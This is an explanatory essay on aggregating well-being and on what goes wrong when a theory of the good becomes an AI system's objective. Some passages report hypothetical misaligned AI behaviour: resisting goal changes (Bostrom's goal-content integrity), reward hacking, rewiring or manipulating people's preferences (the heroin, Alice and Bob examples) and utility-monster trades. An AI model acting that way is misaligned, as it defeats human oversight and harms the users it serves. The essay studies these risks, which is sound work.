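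### Harsanyi's theorem

Someone who accepts impartiality still has to decide what to do when one person's good conflicts with another's. The obvious method is to add up everyone's well-being, but this needs a justification, since we could instead give priority to whoever is worst off. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave a mathematical argument for adding that starts from assumptions about risk.

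The argument uses "utility" in the technical sense defined by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. We can set the utility of the worst outcome for Ben at 0 and the best at 100. If he is indifferent between a week in Wales and a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 70 per cent chance of the worst, then the week has a utility of 30. Harsanyi made three assumptions.

1. Each person's preferences between gambles fit expected utility theory, so a gamble is worth the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
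2. The preferences of society, or of someone judging on its behalf, fit the same theory.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, society is indifferent too.

It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, apart from a constant that makes no difference to any choice:

S = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

In the formula, u is a person's utility and w is the weight society gives it. If society also prefers whatever some people prefer and nobody opposes, then every weight is positive.

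An example with two people shows where the adding comes from. Write each outcome with A's utility first and B's second, and compare two coin tosses:

- Toss P gives (10, 0) on heads and (0, 8) on tails.
- Toss Q gives (10, 8) on heads and (0, 0) on tails.

Both tosses give A an even chance of 10 and B an even chance of 8, so A and B are each indifferent between them, and society must be too. Since society values a toss at the average of its two outcomes, the values of (10, 0) and (0, 8) must add up to the same total as the values of (10, 8) and (0, 0). If we set the value of (0, 0) at zero, the value of both people doing well equals the value of only A doing well plus the value of only B doing well. Society therefore can't add a bonus when both do well or a penalty when only one does.

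Peter Diamond attacked the assumption about society's preferences in 1967. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a medicine and two patients, A and B, who need it equally. If giving the dose to A is as good as giving it to B, Harsanyi's assumptions imply that tossing a coin is no better than simply giving it to A. Many people think the toss is better, because it gives B a fair chance. A defender of Harsanyi can say that tossing a coin is useful only because it stops doctors from favouring their friends. This explains part of the coin's appeal, but B might still feel wronged if a doctor with no favourites gave the dose to A without a toss.

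Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark questioned whether Harsanyi's theorem has anything to do with adding up well-being. *Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism* is one of several later discussions of their objection. Suppose that A and B are cautious, and that their utility in Harsanyi's sense is the square root of their well-being. In one outcome A has a well-being of 16 and B has 0, and in another they each have 4. Total well-being is 16 in the unequal outcome and 8 in the equal one. But the utilities are 4 + 0 and 2 + 2, so Harsanyi's sum, with equal weights, is 4 in both. Harsanyi thought that the risks people will take for something show how much it matters to them. If he was right, utility and well-being can't differ in this way. But someone may turn down a gamble because she dislikes risk, not because the prize is worth little to her.

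The theorem also leaves the weights and the units open. Take two options:

| | A's utility | B's utility | Sum | Sum with B's unit doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Option Y | 0 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

The sum is higher for X, but if we double B's utilities it is higher for Y. B's choices fit both scales, just as a room's temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If he is indifferent between a certain 4 and an even chance of 0 or 8, then on the new scale he is indifferent between a certain 8 and an even chance of 0 or 16. Giving A and B equal weights doesn't help, because "equal" has no meaning here until someone has decided how much of A's utility matches one unit of B's.

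### Comparing one person with another

Many economists have concluded that nobody can make this decision scientifically. Harsanyi acknowledges at the start of his paper that the simple idea of social welfare as a sum of measurable utilities could not withstand criticism from the followers of Vilfredo Pareto. Without comparisons between people, we can recommend a change that helps someone and harms nobody, but we can't choose between X and Y.

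In 1938 the economist Lionel Robbins retold a story about a British official in India who explained utilitarianism to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin said it couldn't be right, because he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with this view, but he thought his own belief in people's equal capacity for happiness was a moral assumption, and he knew of no experiment that would prove the Brahmin wrong.

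Maximising the sum of people's good requires comparing how much each person would gain, while putting the worst-off first requires comparing how well off people are. A nurse with one dose of painkiller may know that Ann is in more pain than Ben without knowing which of them the dose would help more.

Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that we can compare different people's gains by counting the smallest increases in happiness that each person can notice, an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. If a change raises A's happiness by three noticeable steps and B's by five, then B gains more, provided that each step counts equally. But if two people's happiness ranges from the same agony to the same bliss, and one can notice 200 steps along the way and the other only 100, it isn't obvious that the more sensitive person has twice as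 much to gain. The method also suits hedonists much better than desire theorists, because on a desire theory a man whose friends secretly despise him may be worse off without noticing any change.

Harsanyi thought that people make comparisons by imagining themselves in someone else's position with that person's tastes, as Hare's trumpeter has to do. This is how most people decide which of two friends needs their help more. The method is less reliable between people who have little in common, and the Brahmin would presumably have claimed that he had used it.

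A simpler proposal is to set everyone's worst option at 0 and their best at 1. Option X then scores 1 for A and 0 for B, option Y does the reverse, and the two tie. But suppose we discover an option Z that would give A 20, twice what X gives him, and B nothing. X now scores only 0.5 for A, so Y beats X by 1 to 0.5, although neither A nor B has changed his mind about X or Y. The method also assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, which is false if A is choosing a sandwich and B is choosing whether to have an operation.

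Rough comparisons seem much safer than exact ones. If Y gave B 800 instead of 8, we could shrink his unit to a fiftieth of its size and Y would still win, by 16 to 10. Most people can agree, without a theory of measurement, that a broken leg is worse for one person than a missed bus is for another. But a rule that must settle every close case needs an exact exchange rate between different people's units, and no one has found a way to establish one without making a moral judgement.

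### Combining several goods

Someone who thinks that pleasure, fulfilled desires and meaning are all good for people might hope to combine them without measuring any of them. One way is to rank the options by each good and take a majority vote. Suppose that a council can pay for a summer festival (X), a cash grant to every household (Y), or a project in which volunteers restore a canal (Z), and that the rankings are as follows:

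| Ranked by | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | X | Y | Z |
| Desire | Y | Z | X |
| Meaning | Z | X | Y |

The festival ranks above the grants on pleasure and meaning, the grants rank above the canal on pleasure and desire, and the canal ranks above the festival on desire and meaning. So whichever option the council chooses, two of the three rankings place another option above it.

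The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this one among voters in 1785. When there is a cycle, whoever decides the order of the votes has a lot of power. If the council first compares the festival with the grants and then puts the winner against the canal, it will restore the canal. If it starts with the grants and the canal, it will hold the festival. Giving each option 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second doesn't help either, since all three get 3 points. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, every method that combines only people's rankings violates at least one of a few modest-looking conditions.

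Rankings leave out how much better one option is than another. An objective list theorist can put this back by scoring each option for each good, but then the list needs weights:

| | Festival (X) | Grants (Y) | Canal (Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Desire | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| Meaning | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Total with equal weights | 17 | 16 | 15 |
| Total if desire counts double | 19 | 25 | 19 |
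| Total if meaning counts double | 22 | 17 | 24 |

Each set of weights produces a different winner. Equal weights also involve a judgement, because they treat one point of pleasure as worth one point of meaning. If the council had scored meaning out of 20 instead of 10, equal weights would have counted it twice as heavily. This is the same problem as choosing a unit for B. The council could ask residents how they would trade one good for another, but residents may disagree. Someone who thinks meaning is good for people whether or not they want it also has no reason to treat their answers as final.

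The alternative is to accept that some options can't be ranked against each other. Ruth Chang, Larry Temkin and Parfit have challenged the idea that goodness fits on a single number line. Suppose that neither the festival nor the canal seems better. If they were equal, adding one more band to the festival should make it the better choice. If it still doesn't seem better than the canal, the two were not equal, and may not be comparable in that way. Many people seem to find this when choosing between careers. A council that takes this view can still reject any plan that is worse in every respect, but it needs another way to choose among the rest, such as a vote or a lottery.

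The council will also have to remember what it has already turned down. Otherwise it might switch from the festival with the extra band to the canal, since neither is better, and later switch from the canal to the festival without the extra band, for the same reason. Each switch would be permissible, but the council would end up with a worse festival than the one it started with.

### The monist's reply

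A monist thinks that only one kind of thing is good in itself for people, and hedonists are the most familiar example. Sidgwick argued that anyone who counts truth, beauty or freedom as goods alongside happiness needs a standard for comparing them with one another and with happiness. He gave the example of the dispute over experiments on live animals, in which people had to decide how much pain a gain in knowledge could justify. He had looked for a systematic answer that didn't rely on happiness and found none worth considering. He also thought that people tend to value knowledge and beauty roughly in proportion to the happiness they produce.

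This argument gives us strong reason to think pluralism is inconvenient but weaker reason to think it is false, because there may be several goods even if we have no formula for comparing them. Mill's account of happiness also shows that putting several goods under one name doesn't guarantee that we can measure them on one scale. If virtue, money and power can all be parts of happiness, and someone wants each for its own sake, he can't work out how much of one to give up for another just from being told to promote happiness.

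Pummer (2017), in *Lopsided Lives*, gives monists a different argument. Pummer finds it plausible that if a life has no pleasure and enough pain, there is a limit to how good it can be, however much knowledge, friendship or other goods it contains. A simple weighted sum has no such limit. If the pain counts for −1,000 and knowledge for +1,000,000, the life scores 999,000.

Pluralists could add a rule that the limit applies only to pleasureless lives with at least 1,000 units of pain. But suppose two pleasureless lives each have a million units of knowledge, and one has 999.9 units of pain while the other has 1,000. If the limit is 50, the life with slightly less pain scores about 999,000 and the other can't exceed 50. It is very hard to believe that a tiny extra pain could make so much difference. Pummer shows that the problem returns if pluralists also require a minimum amount of pleasure.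 He doubts that making the threshold vague will help, because some leading theories of vagueness still imply a sharp line somewhere. Hedonists avoid the problem because they hold that a life of pure pain can't be good at all.

Pluralists can deny that the limit exists, but then they must say that enough knowledge could make up for any amount of agony. They could instead cap what knowledge and friendship can add to any life, and lower the cap gradually as pain increases. This would avoid the sudden jump, though it would limit how much a happy scholar could gain from learning more. That seems tolerable, and certainly no worse than having to prefer an oyster's life to Haydn's if the oyster lives long enough.

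Monism would solve only part of the council's problem. If pleasure were the only good, the council would not have to weigh it against meaning, but it would still have to decide how much of A's pleasure is worth giving up for B's.

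## What happens when one theory of the good becomes a machine's objective

People who hold a mistaken theory of well-being usually do little harm because of it. A father who believes that pleasure is the only good will still read to his daughter and keep his promises, because he loves her and would be ashamed to let people down. His theory is only one of many influences on him. An AI system may have no influence besides its objective function, which is the quantity its designers build or train it to maximise. Whatever they leave out of that function has no effect on which option the system chooses.

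The father can also change his mind, but Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that a very capable system would have a reason to keep its goal and to stop people altering it. The system is more likely to achieve almost any long-term goal if it still has that goal later. Bostrom calls this "goal-content integrity" and allows for exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to become more compassionate. The argument applies to systems that plan ahead to achieve something, and it doesn't show that every program that answers questions will resist correction.

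### What it costs to leave out a good

Suppose a system has 10 units of resources to divide between people's pleasure (p) and the meaning in their lives (m), and its designers have told it to maximise pleasure alone. It will spend all 10 on pleasure. How bad this is depends on how the two goods really combine:

| Pleasure and meaning | True value is √(p × m) | True value is √p + √m | True value is p + m |
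|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 9 and 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 7 and 3 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 10 |
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 10 |

If true value is √(p × m), neither good is worth anything without the other, and the system achieves 0 out of a possible 5. If true value is p + m, one good can fully replace the other, and the designers' mistake loses nothing. But if a unit of meaning were worth three of pleasure, the system would achieve only 10 out of a possible 30. In the middle case, where each extra unit of a good adds less value, the system loses about 29 per cent of the possible value.

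The father is probably near the third row. He thinks only pleasure matters, but his habits and affections give him some meaning anyway, so even if the goods can't replace each other he loses only about 8 per cent. Making the system more powerful doesn't help. With 1,000 units, the system could reach 500 by splitting them evenly, but it would still spend them all on pleasure and get 0.

It is unclear which column describes human lives. Crisp's novelist, who achieves a great deal and enjoys none of it, suggests that a good life needs at least some enjoyment. But a newborn can do well without any purpose, so a strict product of pleasure and meaning can't be right for everyone. A designer who doesn't know which column applies could split the resources evenly, since no other split does better in any of the three, but this only works for goods the designer has thought of.

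### The search for one simple goal

In *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky (2007) complained about people who kept telling him they had found the one simple goal to program into a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. He thought people have many values that don't derive from one another. For example, a mother doesn't love her daughter as a means to some further goal. He thought we should no more expect to compress human morality into a simple function than to compress a large computer file into 10 bits.

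One of Yudkowsky's examples is someone who wants the machine to maximise complexity. When asked about mothers and daughters, this person says that the machine will encourage their love because the relationship is so complex. Yudkowsky replies that a machine maximising complexity would look for something more complex still. Someone who recommends complexity because it leads to love also evidently values love itself, since otherwise they would have to say that a mother's love matters only because it is complicated.

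This test is useful for any single goal, including pleasure and meaning. But it measures what people value, not what is good for them, so Yudkowsky's argument is stronger as a warning that people wouldn't like the result than as a refutation of hedonism.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, made a similar case with a thought experiment. An unstoppable "Golem Genie" gives you fifty years to give it a set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe for ever. The genie takes every instruction literally. Philosophers have found counterexamples to every moral theory so far, and the genie would make them real. For example, if you told it to minimise human suffering, it could painlessly kill everyone.

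### Pleasure and desire as targets

A machine told to maximise pleasure might fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating the best experience it can have. If told to maximise human pleasure, it might instead alter our brains so that lying still on the ground feels as good as possible. Muehlhauser and Helm think our dislike of such worlds suggests that pleasure isn't the only thing we value. This is the experience machine argument on a larger scale, and a hedonist can again say that our dislike is a mistake.

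Even a hedonist should worry about how a machine's designers define pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm consider a machine that counts any reward signal as pleasure, including activity in the brain's dopamine system. If Robinson and Berridge are right that dopamine produces wanting rather than liking, such a machine could give everyone overwhelming cravings and no enjoyment.

A machine that maximises satisfied desires can change the desires, so a desire theory isn't necessarily safer just because most people don't want to lie on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm give two reasons why changing desires might be easier than giving people what they want now. Many people's own preferences are contradictory, so no world could satisfy them all. Different people's preferences also conflict, and the machine could remove the conflict by making everyone want something that is easy to supply.

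Maximising the simple sum of satisfied desires gives a machine reason to do this even when no desires conflict. Carla, the novelist who never got her boat, had a well-being of 10. A machine could leave her existing desires alone and add a desire, with a strength of 50, for the sun to rise each morning. Her total would go up to 60 with almost no effort from the machine.

The designers could tell the machine to satisfy only the desires people have today. It would then keep satisfying those desires after they became outdated, like the one for rock and roll at a fiftieth birthday party. The designers could instead allow people's desires to change only in ways that people would approve of. Muehlhauser and Helm favour something of this kind, an "ideal preference" theory. This approach requires the machine to learn a great deal about people, perhaps by inferring values from behaviour, and someone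 still has to decide which changes count as improvements.

### Does a machine that understands people still need the warning?

Much of the genie story depends on the genie taking instructions literally. *Fake Utility Functions* and the Golem Genie both predate large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. These models learn from vast amounts of human writing and often interpret vague requests sensibly. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that they absorb human values along with human knowledge.

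He still accepts that nobody can write a complete objective function by hand. Even someone buying a product could list 24 criteria, such as price, safety and elegance, and these may not simply add up, just as pleasure and meaning don't in the first column of the table. The fable of King Midas illustrates the problem: he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and found he couldn't eat. The problem also occurs in AI training as "reward hacking", where systems find loopholes that raise their scores without doing what the designers intended.

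Heylighen disagrees more sharply with Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which says that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. He thinks that a system without values would have no way to tell which of countless possibilities were worth considering, so intelligence and values can't vary independently. He may be right that a language model needs to understand what matters to people, but Bostrom's thesis is about what a system aims at. A system can understand human values without aiming at them, just as a con artist understands what matters to his victims.

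Heylighen's discussion of Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, suggests a more practical safeguard. Ashby thought that achieving a goal usually means keeping many variables within acceptable limits, rather than making one as large as possible. If the system in the table had to keep both pleasure and meaning at 3 or above, it could never score below 4.6 in the first column, even if it otherwise maximised only pleasure. Such minimums protect people from the worst effects of a wrong theory, provided they cover the right goods.

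A machine may also be safe without a correct theory of the good. A system that reliably stops when people tell it to could presumably manage with a much cruder account of well-being than the genie, which never stops. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* criticises one of the central arguments of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

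### Giving people more options

Power to act is an attractive target because a machine could increase it without knowing what people want to do with it. Researchers have a measure for this called "empowerment", which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what happens next:

E = max I(A; S)

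In the formula, A is the agent's action and S is the state that follows. I is the mutual information between them, which measures in bits how much you learn about one from knowing the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose among its actions, including at random. If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about.

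Suppose Ann is in a hall with four doors that lead to four different rooms. Her empowerment is 2 bits, because it takes two bits to specify one of four rooms. If someone locks two of the doors, it falls to 1 bit. If all four are open but each sends her to a random room, it is 0, because her choice doesn't affect where she ends up.

Evan Ellis, Vivek Myers and colleagues applied the idea to programming in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025). They trained an assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time. It made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them 31 per cent more often. It also helped simulated programmers solve nearly three times as many hard problems as an assistant that had only learned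 to imitate examples. The human study is small, and programmers at work have unusually clear goals, but the results suggest that leaving decisions to people can make an assistant more useful.

Helping several people at once is harder. In *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025), Claire Yang, Maya Cakmak and Max Kleiman-Weiner built simple grid worlds in which an assistant shares a space with more than one simulated person. When the assistant maximised one person's empowerment, it could greatly reduce another's influence and rewards. Maximising everyone's empowerment together reduced the problem, but the person the assistant was meant to help did less well.

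Adding up people's bits doesn't settle who should lose options so that someone else can gain them. Suppose moving a cupboard would raise Ann's options from 4 to 32 and cut Ben's from 8 to 2. Ann goes from 2 bits to 5 and Ben from 3 to 1, so the total rises from 5 to 6 and the assistant moves the cupboard. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham propose an objective that penalises inequality in power. With a strong enough penalty, the assistant would leave the cupboard where it is. But choosing the strength of the penalty is a moral judgement, as is choosing the weights in Harsanyi's sum.

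Empowerment also counts outcomes regardless of whether they are worth having. A choice between four flavours of ice cream and a choice between four careers both come to 2 bits, and an assistant that maximised empowerment would help a burglar open doors as readily as it would help a locksmith. So, like Sen's capabilities, empowerment is a poor guide to how well people's lives are going.

### Meaning as a target

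If meaning is whatever people report on a questionnaire, a machine could supply it with an injection, as the gods do for Sisyphus in Taylor's thought experiment. An objective account of meaning would rule this out, but only if the designers could say which purposes are worthwhile.

A very capable machine might achieve worthwhile purposes itself instead of leaving them to people. If it cures every patient before the nurses arrive, the patients are better off, but the nurses have lost work that mattered. Telling the machine to preserve people's opportunities to help could be worse, because keeping some patients ill would then serve its objective.

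Yudkowsky considers a superintelligence that wants everything for us that we want for ourselves, except control over our lives and the achievement of our own goals. He mentions Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" as an old version of this dystopia, and says that leaving out a single value could lead to a fate worse than death. But an omission doesn't always lead to disaster. In the table, leaving out meaning does so only in the first column. Control over one's own life is plausibly a good that other goods can't replace, but they probably can replace many of the things people value, such as a favourite sport.

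### Could an AI system have well-being?

An objective of maximising well-being must also specify whose well-being counts. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that some existing AI systems may already have lives that can go well or badly, although many people would exclude machines.

Language agents combine a language model with stored memories, goals and plans. In a simulated town called Smallville, one agent had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers to plan the event. On a common view, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On this view, the agent desired the party, so a desire theorist who accepts it should say that the party was good for the agent.

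If pleasure is a distinctive feeling, as Bramble thinks, language agents probably don't have any. If it consists of wanting one's experiences, they might have it, perhaps after small changes to their design. An objective list of goods could include knowledge and achievement, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that AI systems can have both. Their example of achievement is Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft and keeps adding to a library of its own skills.

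Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think it is an open question whether language agents are conscious. They also doubt that a being must be conscious for anything to be good for it, though most people will disagree. They imagine a being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences, and suppose that its successes do it no good. If we gave it a single permanent experience of a blank white field, it is hard to see why its successes would start to benefit it. They conclude that consciousness can't be a general requirement for well-being.

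Someone who accepts Bramble's experience requirement can agree about the white field and say that the being lacks any experience *of* its successes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject the requirement, partly because of the experience machine, so their argument will mainly persuade people who already think that something can benefit us without affecting how our lives feel.

They also have to explain why Microsoft doesn't have well-being, since people often talk about what a company wants. They compare Microsoft to a marionette. If Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer's thoughts about what Microsoft is doing help explain the lawsuit, just as a puppeteer's thoughts help explain what a marionette does. But this reply may also rule out well-being in language agents. If the language model inside an agent works like a novelist, deciding what a character who wants to hold a party would do next, its role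 may be like the puppeteer's.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't claim to have proved their case, but they recommend extreme caution and think it would be wrong to lower an AI system's well-being without a compensating benefit. However, an objective function that counts the well-being of AI systems creates an obvious shortcut. If an agent's desire is a sentence in a text file, someone can replace it with one that is easier to satisfy and run a million copies of the agent, which might do more good than a hospital on a theory that adds up satisfied desires.

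### The dispute over utilitarians at AI companies

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks some people in the industry might accept trades of this kind. In September 2026 he published *Suicidal Compassion* in AI Frontiers, an attack on total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of everyone's well-being, whatever their species. He argues that if AI systems could turn resources into pleasure much more efficiently than people can, utilitarians would have to give the resources to the AI systems, even if humanity died out.

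Philosophers call a being like this a "utility monster". Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have discussed a compromise in which such AI systems get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get the rest. Suppose there are 10,000 units of resources, and each produces 1,000 units of well-being in an AI system or 1 in a human. Giving everything to the AI systems produces 10,000,000 units of well-being, while the compromise produces 9,999,001. A utilitarian would lose almost nothing by accepting the compromise, but on these numbers the total is still higher if humans get nothing. *The problem(s) with utilitarianism*, by the economist Noah Smith, argues that flaws in the theory once treated as side-notes will become much more glaring in the age of AI.

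Hendrycks's evidence about the companies is weaker than his philosophical argument. He cites an estimate by the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. Critch estimates that another 5 per cent are comfortable with it because they think AI will be fitter to survive, a view Hendrycks associates with "accelerationists", who want to maximise intelligence and energy use. These are one person's estimates, and someone can think AI will be morally superior without being a utilitarian.

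Hendrycks also lists friendships and marriages that connect Anthropic's staff to the founders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. These ties don't show what the people involved believe. Before the essay appeared, one of those founders, MacAskill, had complained in Mounk's interview *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism* that people confuse the movement with utilitarianism.

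Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of these people would endorse extinction, and is mainly worried about risk. If voters decided to limit the power of AI systems and keep humans in charge, a utilitarian who thought this would greatly reduce future well-being might be tempted to release the systems anyway. Hendrycks wants the government to block the influence of such people once AI can do more of the research itself. That would be a drastic response to a theory of ethics, and it would need better evidence than the essay provides.

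One reader who replied in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a utilitarian can want humans to stay in control, because AI systems may not be capable of well-being, or may suffer. The same reader complained that Hendrycks treats impartiality as false because it leads to a conclusion he dislikes. Slave owners would also have disliked what impartiality implied for them. The comparison is a fair warning about relying on what most people currently find acceptable, but philosophers often reject theories because of their implications, and it would be odd to make an exception for human extinction.

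Another reader argued that utilitarians have no reason to welcome a superintelligence that escapes human control, because it would pursue arbitrary goals instead of anyone's well-being. An earlier forum post, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, suggests why this may not follow. If the good consists in beings getting what they prefer, it matters little in itself whether AI systems share human preferences. On that view, a machine that wanted only paperclips and filled the galaxy with them could be extremely well off. A hedonist would say the paperclips were worthless unless the machine or somebody else enjoyed them.

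Hendrycks proposes to replace impartiality with a theory of his own. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, says that an agent should add up everyone's well-being after multiplying each individual's well-being (w) by how closely that individual is connected to the agent (c):

Value = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + cₙwₙ

Under Hendrycks' theory, a mother whose connection to her daughter is 0.5 and to each stranger 0.01 should save her daughter rather than 40 strangers, but not rather than 60. This is closer to how most parents think than strict impartiality is. But a forum reader calculated from a table in the paper that the family dog would get about 75 per cent as much weight as all strangers from different cultures combined. The same reader worried that the theory would justify favouring people of one's own sex or race, which Hendrycks denies. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, a post on the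 blog Bentham's Bulldog, had already attacked the theory, describing it as making moral concern depend on how similar others are to oneself.

Eigenism also doesn't give everyone a common objective. Under its formula, the mother favours her daughter and a neighbour favours his son, so both can follow it and still fight over the last place in a lifeboat. An AI system that applied the formula from its own position might give most weight to its own copies. To prevent this, its designers would have to specify whose connections it should use, and the mother and the neighbour would each have a reason to want theirs chosen.

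## Learning the target from people instead of choosing it

If the mother and her neighbour can't agree on a formula, they might still agree to let a machine work out what people value by watching them. Researchers call this value learning. Part of its appeal is that nobody has to write a complete list of goods in advance.

1. The system observes what people do.
2. It assumes some relation between what people do and what they value.
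3. It uses that assumption to infer an objective from the behaviour.
4. It acts to achieve the objective.

A common assumption is that people usually choose what they value more, but sometimes make mistakes. Mathematically, the odds of someone choosing one option over another are e^d to 1, where d is how much more they value the first. Suppose Dan can have a cigarette or a mint after each meal, and takes the cigarette 19 times out of 20. The odds are 19 to 1, so d is about 2.9. A system that uses this formula infers that Dan values a cigarette 2.9 units more than a mint, so it keeps supplying him with cigarettes.

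This conclusion depends on a theory of well-being that counts whatever Dan's choices show he wants. A hedonist would ask how much he enjoys the cigarettes, because craving can grow even when pleasure doesn't. Someone who counts only informed desires would ask what he would choose if he fully appreciated the risks. An objective list theorist whose list includes health might treat each of the 19 cigarettes as a mistake. All of them can accept the same record of what Dan did, so watching him for longer won't show which of them is right.

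### Armstrong's heroin model

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, built a small model of how learning a target from people can go wrong. In *Heroin model*, an AI system can force heroin on a woman or leave her alone. If it forces heroin on her, she desperately seeks more. If it doesn't, she makes a moderate effort to avoid the drug. The system assumes that she is rational and that it can't change her preferences.

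At first the system has little information about people, but it assigns a probability of over 90 per cent to heroin being bad for her, so it leaves her alone. Then it learns exactly how she would react in each case. Assuming that she is rational, it concludes that she strongly likes heroin if someone forces it on her, and mildly prefers to avoid it otherwise. In Armstrong's numbers, forcing the drug on her is now worth 2 and leaving her alone is worth 1, so the system forces it on her, treating her worse than it did before it could predict her reactions.

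A commenter on the post objected that her behaviour doesn't support those numbers either. Here are two accounts of what she values:

| | Has had heroin, seeks more | Has had heroin, avoids more | Hasn't had it, avoids it | Hasn't had it, seeks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Account B | −990 | −1,000 | 1 | 0 |

On both accounts, she seeks more heroin once she has had some, because 10 is better than 0 and −990 is better than −1,000, and she avoids it if she has had none. But the system should give her heroin on account A, since 10 is more than 1, whereas on account B giving it to her would be a disaster. Subtracting the same number from every outcome would make no difference, but account B subtracts 1,000 only from the outcomes in which she has had heroin, and she never gets to choose between those outcomes and the others.

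Armstrong replied that the system would need a way to put the two sides on a common scale. He had meant her desperate search for more heroin as evidence that the drug was very rewarding. The commenter asked why the search wasn't equally good evidence that being without heroin had become very unpleasant, and Armstrong accepted the point.

The commenter suggested looking at whether people try to bring the event about. If the woman would run away from the syringe, that favours account B. This is useful evidence, but it gives her earlier preferences authority over her later ones. A girl might do everything she can to avoid cello lessons, then practise for hours every day once her parents have made her start. Her behaviour has the same pattern as the heroin user's. Most people would trust the woman's earlier preferences and the girl's later ones, because they already think music is good for people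 and heroin addiction is not.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

The difficulty extends beyond drugs. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she values, and a "planner", which turns her values into actions and contains all her biases. An observer sees only her actions, and any set of values is compatible with them given a suitable planner. For example, a woman who eats porridge every morning may love it and choose sensibly, hate it and be so irrational that she always picks what she likes least, or not care what she eats and reach for the porridge by reflex.

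Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the values together. But putting a minus sign in front of both barely lengthens the program, and it changes the description from a sensible woman who loves porridge to a perverse one who hates it. One of the simplest explanations is that she values doing exactly what she does at every moment, and so never makes a mistake.

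A believable explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe her biases in detail, though Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values would have to separate what she thinks chocolate is worth from the effect of an irrelevant number. Armstrong and Mindermann also have to assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the correct explanation is a single character long.

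People infer one another's preferences all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is possible because people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which they can't have learned from observation alone. A machine could use the same assumptions. Today's language models have presumably picked up many of them from human writing, so they are unlikely to conclude that people eat porridge because they hate it.

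This reply works much better for porridge than for Dan's cigarettes. Some people write that smokers should be free to enjoy themselves, and others that smokers need help to stop. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgements about rationality differ between cultures, and that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Asking Dan directly would help, but his answer is also behaviour, so the system still has to assume something about when he is honest, well informed and not just trying to please.

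### Preferences that a machine can change

The heroin in Armstrong's model changes what the woman wants, and ordinary software can change people's wants more gently. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore this and order fast food. If the assistant was trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up satisfied, but the way she got there would have horrified her at the start.

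In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would love them if he became a conspiracy theorist. Each day is scored by what he wants that day, so showing them to him scores −100 on the first day and +100 on each later day. Suppose leaving him alone scores 0. Over two days the system gains nothing by converting him, but over ten days it gains −100 + 900 = 800, so it converts him. They argue that recommender systems that maximise clicks over time use much the same rule, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

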